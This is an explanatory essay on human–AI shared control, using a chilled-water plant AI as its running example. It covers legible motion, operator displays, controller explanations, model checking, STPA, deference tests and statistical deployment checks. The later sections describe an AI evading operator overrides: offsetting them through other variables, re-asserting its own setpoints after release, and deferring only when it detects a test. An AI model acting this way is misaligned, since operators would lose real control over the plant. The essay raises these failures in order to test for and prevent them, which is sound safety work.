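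Like the bin-picking program's beliefs, the formula covers only the listed objects, but a real observer who saw the sideways movement might conclude that the robot was reaching for something else or had broken down. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limit how far the path may depart from what people expect. In their studies with novices, exaggerating the movement made the goal clearer up to that limit, but beyond it people found the movement confusing and became less confident about the goal.

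In the original experiment, participants watched the first part of recorded reaching movements, guessed the goal and rated their confidence. Dragan and colleagues counted a movement as more legible if people guessed correctly sooner and with more confidence. The results supported the model and confirmed that legibility and predictability can conflict. But these participants only watched and guessed, whereas a person who shares control also has to act.

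### Which intention to show

People walking towards a robot have to infer what it intends and act on that. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026), 45 participants walked back and forth along a narrow corridor while a wheeled robot repeatedly came the other way. The robot used five control methods, which differed in what its movement signalled. From the recorded paths, the researchers measured how long before their closest approach the person and the robot had settled on a comfortable passing distance.

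| What the robot signalled | Passing distance settled | Rated competence (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.28 s before | 5.05 |
| Its destination | 0.08 s before | 4.62 |
| A passing side chosen in advance | 1.22 s before | 5.05 |
| A passing side adapted to the person | 1.16 s before | 5.66 |
| A passing side adapted to the person, by a second method | 1.63 s before | 5.75 |

People needed to know on which side the robot would pass. Signalling its destination did not help, since anyone could see that it was heading for the other end of the corridor.

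The timing measure doesn't isolate understanding, because the distance also settles sooner if the robot gets out of the way. The robot did about a fifth of the avoiding under the two adaptive methods, compared with 14% when it signalled nothing, so part of their advantage may come from yielding. Participants also rated all five methods similarly on how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was going, but its destination was never in doubt.

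A second group of 45 walked the corridor while listening to a recording and answering questions on a phone. Although their ratings did not consistently reflect it, legible movement still helped them walk smoothly. This is encouraging for control rooms, where operators rarely give one controller their full attention.

A display that tells the chiller's operator that the AI is "minimising energy use" gives the AI's goal but not its next action, like a robot that signals only that it is heading for the end of the corridor. An operator who has just entered 6 °C needs to know what the AI will do with that value.

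### Putting legibility into the reward

A designer can make a controller more legible by rewarding it for actions that reveal its goal. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, did this for a robot arm that a person steers with a game controller. The arm infers which object the person wants and blends in its own help. The user can't see the result of that inference, and if two objects stand close together, efficient help towards one looks like help towards the other. The program therefore chooses the action with the highest value of

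λ · L + Q

Q is higher the closer the action brings the arm to the inferred goal. L measures legibility:

L = log P(action | inferred goal) − log P(action | most easily confused goal)

An action has an L of 1.4 if it is four times as probable for the inferred goal as for its closest rival, and an L of 0 if it is equally probable for both. The weight λ sets how much efficiency the arm gives up to make its intentions clear. At λ = 0, the arm moves as efficiently as it can.

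In a simulation with 20 participants, the program paused when the robot was halfway to two neighbouring objects and asked which one the robot had inferred. Participants answered correctly in 54% of trials with λ at 0 (close to guessing), 96% with λ at 5 and 99% with λ at 10. Raising λ from 5 to 10 made the movement seem more intuitive but did not improve ratings of collaboration, and some participants found the robot too assertive.

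Fifteen people then used a real arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart. With legible movement, their average input on the controller fell by 27%, but the task took 12% longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9), so their total input fell by roughly 18%.

Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident about the wrong object. Legible movement should make the mistake easier to notice, but in their system a confident robot also takes more control, so the mistake might be harder to correct. A designer could let the arm signal its guess clearly while the person keeps most of the control.

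A detour that makes one party's goal clearer may slow that party but still save the team time. In *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025) simulated pairs of software agents that had to meet at each item of food to collect it. Only the leader knew the order, and the follower had to infer it from the leader's movements. Pairs finished in significantly fewer steps on five of seven grid sizes when the leader was rewarded for legible actions, which made its goal easier to infer. In a second task, where the pair hunted prey that ran away, pairs with legible leaders took about 90 steps instead of 113 on the smallest grid but had no advantage on the two larger ones. Faria and colleagues suggest that signalling gave the prey more time to gather. The software followers all inferred goals by Bayes' rule, so human teammates might benefit less.

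### Setpoints have no visible path

An observer can infer much less about intentions from a setpoint than from a moving arm. If the AI raises the chilled water setpoint from 7 °C to 8 °C, it may be saving electricity, responding to a forecast of drier weather or testing the plant. The setpoint is the same in each case, and the observer may have to wait 15 minutes for the next one.

A plant controller runs indefinitely, so it has no final goal to reach. *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* (2022) adapts legibility to such controllers by comparing policies instead of destinations. Its method takes trained policies and favours actions that help an observer tell the current policy from the others. The designer can also give the observer a separate model, which is useful if operators have a different idea of the AI's aims. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) describes how this method penalises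 actions that would be likely under another policy, and measures how the agent's reward changes as the penalty gets larger.

For a chiller, showing intentions through the choice of temperature could make control worse. Suppose the AI has one policy for saving energy and another for drying the air, and one afternoon both would choose 7 °C. To show that it was following the energy-saving policy, the AI would have to choose some other temperature, even though 7 °C was best. It could instead tell the operator in a line of text, without changing the water temperature.

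The display should answer four questions:

| Operator's question | Example |
|---|---|
| Who controls the setpoint now? | Operator: 6 °C since 14:05, until released |
| What will the AI do next? | After release: rise to 9 °C over 45 minutes |
| Why? | Mild weather, few people in the building. No humidity reading from the fourth floor |
| What would change the plan? | If it is above 24 °C outdoors, the AI will choose 7 °C |

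The first answer guards against mode confusion. The second gives the operator time to object before the water warms up, provided it comes from the controller's actual plan and the display changes when the plan does. In the third, the missing humidity reading is more useful than the weather, because the operator can see from it that they know something the AI doesn't. The fourth lets them compare the plan with their own expectations, so an operator who knows a conference will fill the building at 16:00 can see that the plan doesn't allow for it.

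With haptic shared control, a driver can feel some of the automation's intentions through the steering wheel without looking away from the road. However, a pull to the left feels the same whether the car has detected an obstacle or misread a lane marking, and the driver can infer little from it about the next manoeuvre. George and colleagues asked drivers whether they had understood the automation's behaviour, but drivers may feel that they understand it and still be unable to predict the next turn.

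Force feedback therefore suits corrections that a person must make within a second or two, and a display suits plans that unfold over minutes. An operator who has gone upstairs to look at a laboratory will miss both, so the system should also notify them by phone before it changes a setpoint they have overridden.

### Explaining a learned controller

The reason and conditions for a change are harder to supply when a neural network chose the setpoint, because the network contains no written rule to display. Engineers have to work out its reasons by testing it.

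Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, did so for a controller of three air compressors in a tool factory. They trained it in a simulation and evaluated it on recorded factory data. On a representative day, it would have used about 4% less energy than the installed controller, mainly by keeping the pressure lower. They then examined it in three ways:

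- **Input tests:** they held the pressure at a fixed value, raised the forecast demand step by step and recorded what the controller did.
- **Sensitivity:** they calculated how much a tiny change in each input would alter the output, averaged over 800 random situations.
- **SHAP (Shapley additive explanations):** they divided each decision into contributions from the inputs, measured against the controller's average output.

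SHAP borrows a method from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. Suppose an AI's average chilled-water setpoint is 7 °C and today it chooses 9 °C. Knowing only that the weather is mild would raise the expected setpoint to 8 °C, and knowing only that the building is nearly empty would raise it to 7.5 °C. The weather adds 1 °C if it is counted first and 1.5 °C if it is counted second, so its contribution is the average, 1.25 °C. The empty building accounts for the other 0.75 °C.

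This explains the choice of 9 °C in terms of the AI's own inputs, so it leaves out the damp laboratory, which isn't one of them. The two contributions also don't show the outdoor temperature at which the AI would choose a different value. Input tests can find that temperature. In the compressor study, these tests showed that the output rose smoothly with one compressor but jumped with three, as the controller brought in another machine. An operator could use the position of those jumps to predict when the next compressor will start.

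Sensitivity analysis and SHAP both ranked the current pressure as the most important input, but in one configuration they ranked the demand forecast and one compressor's current load in different orders. A screen that listed the "main reasons" could therefore show different ones depending on the method.

Bezold and colleagues also applied SHAP to a controller that had barely begun training. SHAP ranked that compressor's load first, above the pressure, which makes little physical sense. An engineer could use such a result to reject a bad controller before installation. The study didn't test whether any of the three methods helped operators, and a bar chart of contributions may mean little to someone deciding whether to intervene.

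Explaining single decisions may also not be enough. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller that ran the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. It kept switching a heat store between charging and discharging and never used one of the two units that generate heat and electricity together. The usual rule-based controller behaved quite differently. Lademann and colleagues expect that such unfamiliar patterns may make operators less willing to accept a controller, even one that performs well, though they did not survey any operators.

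In this case, operators would have been right to be reluctant. The learned controller did better in simulation, but over three days in the real plant it cost slightly more to run than the rule-based controller (8.6 versus 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour) and let the supply temperature fall further below target (3.5 °C versus 1.1 °C). The researchers attribute the odd pattern partly to missing forecasts and a reward that gave too little weight to long-term costs. The explanation "the heat store keeps the temperature steady" would have been accurate, but on its own it might have persuaded operators to accept a worse controller. They also needed to know that the controller had no price forecast and was costing more than the old one.

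### Explaining an intervention to a driver

Experiments with drivers offer more direct evidence about what an explanation should contain. *Information vs situation*, a study of trust in automated vehicles, describes an earlier simulator experiment with a car that braked by itself and announced the action in advance. Drivers drove poorly when the message said what the car was doing ("The car is braking"). They drove better when it gave the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), and they preferred that message. Giving both produced the safest driving but also more negative feelings, so choosing a message by drivers' preference alone would not have led to the safest design.

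Dixon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Authoritative Control Interventions in Automated Driving*, studied cars that block the driver's input or take control away. Forty-six participants saw three versions of a text message after such interventions in a simulator. Messages that gave the reason for the intervention improved understanding, trust and appropriate reliance more than messages about who had control. But participants' opinion of the intervention depended mainly on the driving situation and only slightly on the wording.

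Despite these results, a display may still need to show who is in control. A driver can usually feel the car braking but may not know why. The operator of a chiller, however, can't feel who set the temperature.

An explanation also may not make people act sooner. In *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026), a simulator study with 64 drivers, an explanatory display did not significantly shorten takeover times compared with a basic one. A driver with a few seconds to respond has little time to read. The explanation might still help the driver choose the right manoeuvre, which takeover time doesn't measure.

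### Trust without better judgement

Critics argue that explanations can make people trust a system more without making them better at judging it. Studies of how people use explanations give this some support. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 participants simulated drives in which the car's explanations were sometimes wrong. These errors lowered participants' ratings of the car's driving ability, although the driving was identical. In an experiment reported in *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), participants rated the accuracy of a car's explanations (3.96) as more important than its driving ability (3.49) in deciding whether to rely on it.

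Rating the car lower for a wrong explanation is reasonable if the explanation and the driving depend on the same perception. A car that reports a pedestrian where there is only a signpost may also brake for the signpost. Explanations written by a separate language model, whether wrong or fluent and correct, are much weaker evidence of how well the car drives. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) warns that a conversational assistant could make this even harder to judge, because people who trust it for its good directions might also trust its control of the car. It also points out that trusting a system, using it and understanding its limits are different things, so a rating of one can't replace ratings of the others.

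A better measure is whether people who see the explanation can predict the controller's next action and override it at the right times. Suppose operators review 100 of the AI's setpoints, of which 20 are mistakes. The numbers here are invented to show how the measures can diverge:

| | Mistakes overridden (of 20) | Good setpoints overridden (of 80) | Total overrides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
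| No explanation | 10 | 16 | 26 | 74 |
| Persuasive explanation | 5 | 8 | 13 | 77 |
| Informative explanation | 16 | 8 | 24 | 88 |

The persuasive explanation halves both justified and needless overrides. Operators get no better at telling good setpoints from bad ones, since 38% of their overrides are justified with or without it. They still make more correct decisions overall, because the AI is usually right and they override it less. Compared with no explanation, they make eight fewer needless overrides but miss five more of the AI's mistakes, which is worthwhile only if a missed mistake does less than 1.6 times as much harm as a needless override. With the informative explanation, 67% of overrides are justified.

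A count of overrides alone would favour persuasive explanations, whether or not the AI is right. An evaluation therefore has to include cases in which the AI is wrong, and report overrides of correct and incorrect decisions separately.

The objection is strongest against explanations that the operator cannot check, such as "The AI is 95% confident in 9 °C." If the explanation is "No humidity reading from the fourth floor", an operator who has just been in the damp laboratory has a reason to keep the override, and one who knows that the floor is empty has a reason to release it.

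## Testing whether shared control is safe

If a display shows that a 6 °C setting will stay in force until released, someone has to check that it does, in every mode and after every sequence of commands. No single method can establish this. A computer can search every state of a simplified model, but the model leaves out some behaviour. Tests of the real controller with real operators include behaviour that the model omits, but they cover far fewer situations.

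### Searching an autopilot for surprises

To find mode confusion by model checking, an engineer describes both the machine and its user's beliefs as state machines. A program then tries every possible sequence of events and reports any that causes a mismatch between the two. Rushby (2002) applied this method in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* to an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulated missions.

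The autopilot had a pitch mode, which controlled how the aircraft climbed, and a separate setting called altitude capture, which made it stop at a chosen altitude. The incident went like this:

1. Air traffic control cleared the crew to climb to 5,000 ft. The captain entered that altitude, which armed altitude capture.
2. Soon after the aircraft passed 4,000 ft, the autopilot switched itself to a mode for levelling off smoothly. This switch disarmed altitude capture.
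3. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to climb faster, which took the autopilot out of the levelling mode.
4. Nothing now limited the climb. The aircraft passed 5,000 ft at about 4,000 ft per minute, and the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." It levelled off at about 5,500 ft.

The only sign that capture had disarmed was that one label on the display went blank.

Rushby's model of the autopilot had two variables: the pitch mode and whether capture was armed. A third variable represented the pilot's belief that capture, once armed, stays on until the aircraft reaches its altitude or the pilot cancels it. The program checked that this statement held in every state:

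pilot believes capture is on = (capture is armed OR autopilot is levelling off)

In 0.24 seconds it found a sequence of three events that broke the rule and matched what happened in the simulator: the pilot arms capture, the aircraft nears its target altitude, and the pilot selects a new climb rate.

Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had examined the same incident by hand and proposed a repair. When Rushby put their repair into the model, the program found a new surprise, and fixing that one exposed another:

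| Change to the autopilot | Next surprise the program found |
|---|---|
| Capture stays armed until the autopilot starts to hold an altitude | Pressing "altitude hold" during the climb cancels capture, but the pilot thinks it is still armed |
| "Altitude hold" no longer cancels capture | If the pilot presses the capture button during levelling off, the pilot thinks capture is off, but the aircraft still levels off |
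| The capture button does nothing during levelling off | None |

The final check covered all seven reachable states, but it assumed that the pilot always knows when a button press has had no effect. In the program, a blocked press changes neither the autopilot nor the modelled pilot's belief. A real pilot who expected the press to cancel the capture could still be surprised.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot, whose belief could flip at any moment. The program then found many mismatches. He added a light that showed when capture was armed, and had the modelled pilot check it before each action. With the light, the pilot's belief was correct after every action. Designers can use this kind of check to compare displays before building them, but it doesn't show whether a busy pilot will look at the light.

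### What the user has to tell apart

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a related method. The designer first decides which of the machine's modes the user has to tell apart to do the task. A program then runs the machine and a simpler model of the user's beliefs together and looks for three kinds of fault, shown here for the chilled-water plant:

| Fault | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
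| Error state | The user believes the machine is in a different mode from the real one | The operator thinks 6 °C still applies, but the plant is using the AI's 9 °C |
| Blocking state | The machine can change mode in a way that the user's model leaves out | The override expires after two hours, but the operator doesn't know about the timer |
| Augmenting state | The user's model includes a change that the machine can't make | The operator expects "release" to return control to the AI, but the AI is switched off |

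The timer that the operator doesn't know about is a fault as soon as the override begins, even though no one will be misled until two hours later. A designer who finds this fault in the model can fix it by adding the expiry time to the screen.

Sometimes training can't help, because the display doesn't show the information the user needs. Rushby notes that Degani and Heymann described an autopilot, then in use, whose pilots could not always predict what their actions would do.

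The written specification can also be flawed. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, looked for ambiguities that could confuse drivers and found 23 transitions for which the specification allowed more than one behaviour. Two systems built from it could therefore respond differently to the same event. In another check, they found 52 transitions that broke at least one of their rules for keeping the driver informed.

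### Limits of model checking

A result from model checking applies only to the model. In their 2013 review, *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu point out that checking an inaccurate model can turn up problems that the real system doesn't have and miss ones that it does.

The user's beliefs are the hardest part to model accurately, because nobody can observe them directly. Rushby suggests using a plausible model, perhaps taken from the training manual, since the aim is to find designs likely to cause mistakes. He also suggests checking a user's model of one aircraft against the behaviour of another, to find what pilots have to relearn when they switch. The same check could help sailors like those on the USS John S. McCain who had come from a ship with different steering.

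The number of states is another obstacle. Suppose a neural network reads 12 sensors and an engineer rounds each reading to one of 20 levels. The number of possible inputs is

20¹² ≈ 4.1 × 10¹⁵

Checking every input at a million a second would take about 130 years. Programs can often check states in groups rather than one by one, but Bolton and colleagues reported that methods for continuous quantities could handle only about six variables at the time.

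An engineer can answer some questions without modelling the neural network. Rushby's model allowed physically impossible sequences, such as reaching an altitude before approaching it. This is acceptable when the aim is to show that something bad never happens, because the model still includes everything the real system can do. Similarly, a model of the chilled-water plant can let the AI write any value to its own priority level at any time. If the operator's 6 °C still applies in every reachable state, no neural network can override it from that level. The proof covers the arbitration rule, but it can't show whether the AI would cancel the effect of the colder water by changing the fan speed.

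### Listing unsafe commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards in the way controllers interact, including when every part is working. It doesn't need a complete model of the software, so engineers can use it with a learned controller. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) divides it into four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
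2. Draw the control structure, showing who commands what and what feedback they receive.
3. Find commands that would be unsafe in some context.
4. Work out why someone or something might issue those commands, or why a safe command might fail to take effect.

For the chilled-water plant, the losses could include spoiled laboratory samples, a damaged chiller and wasted money. The corresponding hazards are damp air, freezing water and excessive energy use. The operator and the AI both send setpoints to the chiller and receive its water temperature, but only the operator knows that the laboratory is damp.

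A command can be unsafe in four ways:

| How the command is unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The AI doesn't lower the setpoint when the building fills up | Damp air |
| Given in the wrong context | The AI writes 9 °C while an operator's 6 °C override is in force | Damp air |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The AI raises the setpoint before an evening event has ended | Damp air |
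| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The operator's 6 °C stays in force for weeks after the laboratory has dried out | Excessive energy use |

Each entry gives the source of the command, the context that makes it unsafe and the hazard it could cause. An entry with only "The AI writes 9 °C" would not show when the command is unsafe, because 9 °C is a good setpoint on most afternoons.

The AI's 9 °C command belongs in the table even if the plant has a priority array. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to include unsafe commands even when a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may fail. Here, an installer might give the AI the operator's priority level by mistake.

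*From Silos to Systems* (2024) reports that STPA's search for unsafe commands worked for AI systems with minimal modification, though whether a command came too early or too late often depended on the social setting as well as the technology. At the evening event, for example, the right time to raise the setpoint depends on when people leave. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) warns that errors in timing and duration may be especially hard to handle when an AI acts much faster than the people supervising it.

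### Safe alone, unsafe together

Analyzing each controller separately can miss a hazard that the two create together. Suppose the AI has chosen 9 °C and slowed the water pump to save electricity, which is safe at that temperature. The operator then enters 6 °C, which is safe at normal flow. But at the slower flow, some of the water can freeze in the chiller and burst a tube.

Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, extend STPA to find such combinations. With two controllers that can each issue two commands, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations to examine. Let the commands be "set the water to 6 °C" and "slow the pump", and suppose that either party can issue both:

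| | Number of combinations |
|---|---|
| One or both commands missing, so no freezing | 7 |
| At least one party issues both commands itself | 7 |
| The operator issues one command and the AI issues the other | 2 |
| **Total** | **16** |

Studying the operator and the AI separately would reveal the danger of one of them issuing both commands. It could miss the two combinations in which each issues one command, because neither does anything unsafe alone.

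The order of the commands also matters. The change is safe if the AI speeds up the pump before the water gets colder, but the chiller may freeze if the operator's command takes effect before the pump responds. Kopeikin and colleagues list eight orders in which two controllers can start and stop their commands. The number of combinations grows quickly. Three controllers with four commands each have 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, even before considering timing, so the researchers developed an algorithm that automates part of the search.

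In the final step of STPA, the engineer asks why the AI might keep the pump slow. It may be using its own commanded value of 9 °C instead of the applied value of 6 °C. Giving it the applied value would help, but the AI might still respond too late. It would be safer for the chiller's local controller to enforce a minimum flow that rises as the water gets colder, whatever the AI and the operator request.

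Kopeikin's *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024) developed the approach into a full method, STPA-Teaming, for finding gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. In a case study of crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together, the method revealed causes of hazards that an earlier analysis of the same system had missed.

A similar extension, STPA-Coordination, checks nine elements of teamwork, including authority, communication and predictability. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a Norwegian course in which operators controlled up to three drones. The operators alternated between directing the mission and handling the aircraft. They sometimes couldn't tell whether a message was an order or a suggestion from a colleague, which delayed tasks.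 Stensrud and colleagues recommend that the screen show who has command authority. Their evidence comes from observing training sessions, so it doesn't show how much the change would help.

STPA lists things to prevent but doesn't estimate how likely they are, and it can miss a hazard that none of the analysts thinks of. The list is still a good source of test cases. For the freezing example, one test would be to override the water temperature while the pump is running slowly.

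### Overriding the AI at random

In a deference test, the tester overrides the AI at random times, with commands of different sizes and durations. Random timing matters because a controller that yields when the plant is steady may not yield when its connection is failing or a chiller is starting.

**Time to yield** runs from the person's command until the equipment has applied it and the AI has stopped issuing contrary commands. The tester should record when each happens, because in a plant with a priority array, the applied value changes at once even if the AI keeps sending 9 °C every second.

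**Compensation through other variables** is harder to detect. The AI might accept 6 °C water and then change the fans and valves so that the laboratory stays damp. In a simulator, the tester can run the same afternoon twice, once with the AI running and once with its other outputs frozen, and compare how much the override changes the humidity:

share cancelled = 1 − (change with the AI running / change with its other outputs frozen)

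Suppose the override lowers the humidity by 10 percentage points with the other outputs frozen, but by only 4 with the AI running. The AI has cancelled 60% of the effect. If the humidity falls by 12 points with the AI running, the cancelled share is −20%, which means that the AI helped. The tester has to measure the result that the operator wanted, because some of the AI's changes to other variables are necessary and do not resist the override, such as speeding up the pump to prevent freezing.

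**Re-assertion after release** tests what the AI does when it gets control back. The tester compares its setpoints with those from an identical run without an override. A gradual return from 6 °C to 9 °C would be normal, but going to 11 °C to recover the lost savings would partly undo the operator's work. The tester should also look for changes over several weeks, because a learning controller may need many overrides before it starts to request setpoints beyond its actual target.

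Some of these tests should take place during ordinary operation, because a controller that can tell a test from normal use could defer to the operator only during tests. One of Langlois and Everitt's algorithms similarly behaved well only in simulation.

### What 300 successes can show

Suppose the AI yields correctly in all 300 trials. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that the test can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

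(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

A controller that ignores one override in every hundred would therefore pass this test about 5% of the time. A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials:

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One failure in 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%. The tester would need about 470 trials with only one failure to bring it back to 1%. The calculation would be meaningless if the tester repeated a failed test until the AI passed and reported only the last run.

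The assumption that trials are independent is often the weakest. If the tester makes 30 overrides on each of ten afternoons, and failures depend mainly on the weather, the test is closer to ten trials than to 300. After ten successes, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%. The result also applies only to the tested version of the controller, under conditions like those in the test. BCOOLER retrained every day, so it would have been a slightly different controller each morning.

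Random trials are an inefficient way to find rare failures. A tester can find more of them by concentrating on difficult conditions, but needs separate trials to estimate how often failures occur in normal use.

### DEPLOY-RL

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) combines a search for failures with a statistical test of whether a trained controller is ready for use. The engineer first writes a "deployment contract", which states the conditions the controller must handle, how often it may fail and what replaces it if the test is inconclusive. In the experiments, 70% of the conditions were normal and 30% were stressful.

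The method works as follows:

1. A program simulates the controller under varied conditions, concentrating on those near the boundary between success and failure that are likely to occur in use.
2. A neural network uses the results to estimate the controller's risk, p̂.
3. The program compares earlier risk estimates with the results of fresh simulations for 500 other controllers. From the errors, it calculates a safety margin, *q*.
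4. It deploys the controller if p̂ + q is at most 0.05 and rejects it if p̂ alone is above 0.05. Otherwise it abstains, and a conventional controller runs the plant.

With a margin of 0.01, for example, the decisions would be:

| Estimated risk p̂ | With margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 0.030 | Deploy |
| 0.045 | 0.055 | Abstain and use the fallback |
| 0.080 | 0.090 | Reject |

Jang and colleagues tested the method on simulations of a paper mill and a standard chemical plant. On average, 4.4% of the controllers it deployed were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. It reached a definite decision for 88.6% of controllers and needed 152 simulations per search, about half as many as that alternative. When the researchers removed the option to abstain, 16.4% of the deployed controllers were unsafe.

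The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results. It ensures that a new controller has at most a 10% chance of being both unsafe and deployed, but the share of deployed controllers that are unsafe can be higher than 10%. If the method deployed 400 of 1,000 controllers, the guarantee would allow 100 of those 400, or 25%, to be unsafe.

"Safe" also has a particular meaning here: the controller fails in no more than 5% of the contract's conditions. Stressful conditions make up 30% of the total, so a controller that never failed in normal conditions could fail in one stressful condition out of six and still pass (30% × 1/6 = 5%). Robust model predictive control, the type of conventional controller used as the fallback, itself had an unsafe rate of 11.2% in the same comparison, although the fallback version kept further from the plant's limits.

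The method does not account for the actions of human operators. In the paper mill, the stressful conditions were sensor noise, delays and drift, but did not include an operator changing the moisture target halfway through a run. Jang and colleagues list human override as an open problem.

An engineer could add overrides to the contract by varying their timing, size and duration, but would have to predict how often operators will intervene. That prediction may become wrong as soon as the controller is in use, because operators adapt to it. They may override it often at first and rarely once they are familiar with it. In the experiments, a 30% mismatch between the contract and actual conditions raised the unsafe rate from 4.4% to 19.4%, and regular recalibration reduced it to 9.2%.

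### Trials with real operators

People do things that no simulated operator does, so a shared controller also needs trials with its intended users. Rushby points out that such trials cover only a small fraction of the possible interactions. They are most useful when the experimenters choose situations found dangerous in the earlier analyses. The experimenters should record whether operators recovered from each problem, as well as their mode awareness.

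Simulators let researchers test dangerous situations safely, but operators may behave differently in a simulator than in real operation. Stensrud and colleagues found that a drone simulator lacked the emotional stress and time pressure of real flights, which limited how well the team skills operators learned there transferred to real flights.

Average performance can hide the moments when people had to step in. In a review, Felippe and colleagues describe an early blood-pressure controller that kept 94.6% of readings within 20% of the target, but staff had to interrupt it in 7 of 60 patients (12%) because the monitoring failed, mostly when shivering disturbed the measurements. They ask researchers to report how many readings they rejected, how often the signal dropped out and how long the system took to turn a measurement into a command. Without these figures, a reader can't tell whether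 one controller is better than another or only had a better sensor.

Regulators already ask for some of this evidence:

| Document | What the manufacturer should show |
|---|---|
| US Food and Drug Administration guidance on physiologic closed-loop control (2023) | The device copes with delays, disturbances and differences between patients; it has a defined fallback; clinicians can understand its state and take over |
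| IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for the same kind of medical device (2007, amended in 2013 and 2020) | The development process covers foreseeable disturbances, a fallback mode, and verification and validation of the whole control loop |
| UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance (in force since 2024) | The driver can override the system; the car monitors the driver's attention and escalates its warnings; the design guards against mode confusion and over-reliance |

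The American guidance is not legally binding, but manufacturers seeking approval have good reason to follow it. Regulation 171 covers systems that the driver must keep supervising, unlike the automated lane keeping in Regulation 157. It requires a review of the manufacturer's documents, tests on tracks and public roads, and safety reports once the cars are in use. Later amendments extend it to some manoeuvres that the system starts itself. None of the three documents sets a maximum rate at which a controller may fail to yield to a person, so the manufacturer has to choose and justify one.

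### Monitoring after installation

Trials are too short to collect some of the evidence. Monitoring the system in use can provide it, but slowly. A building with five overrides a week would take 60 weeks to record 300. Twenty similar buildings running the same version of the AI could do it in three weeks, but engineers would also need to look at each site separately, because one badly installed controller could go unnoticed in the average.

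If the log of commanded and applied values also includes the AI's other actions during an override, engineers can measure the same three things as in the deference test. If the AI overwrites an operator even once, they should investigate immediately rather than wait for enough data to calculate a rate.

Changes to the controller can make earlier evidence out of date. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to derive a rule that if an AI's abilities or autonomy exceed what its safeguards were designed for, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the AI. For the chiller, an update that lets the AI control the fans as well as the water temperature would give it new ways to cancel an operator's override. The AI should keep its old permissions until engineers have repeated the STPA and the deference tests with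 the fans included.
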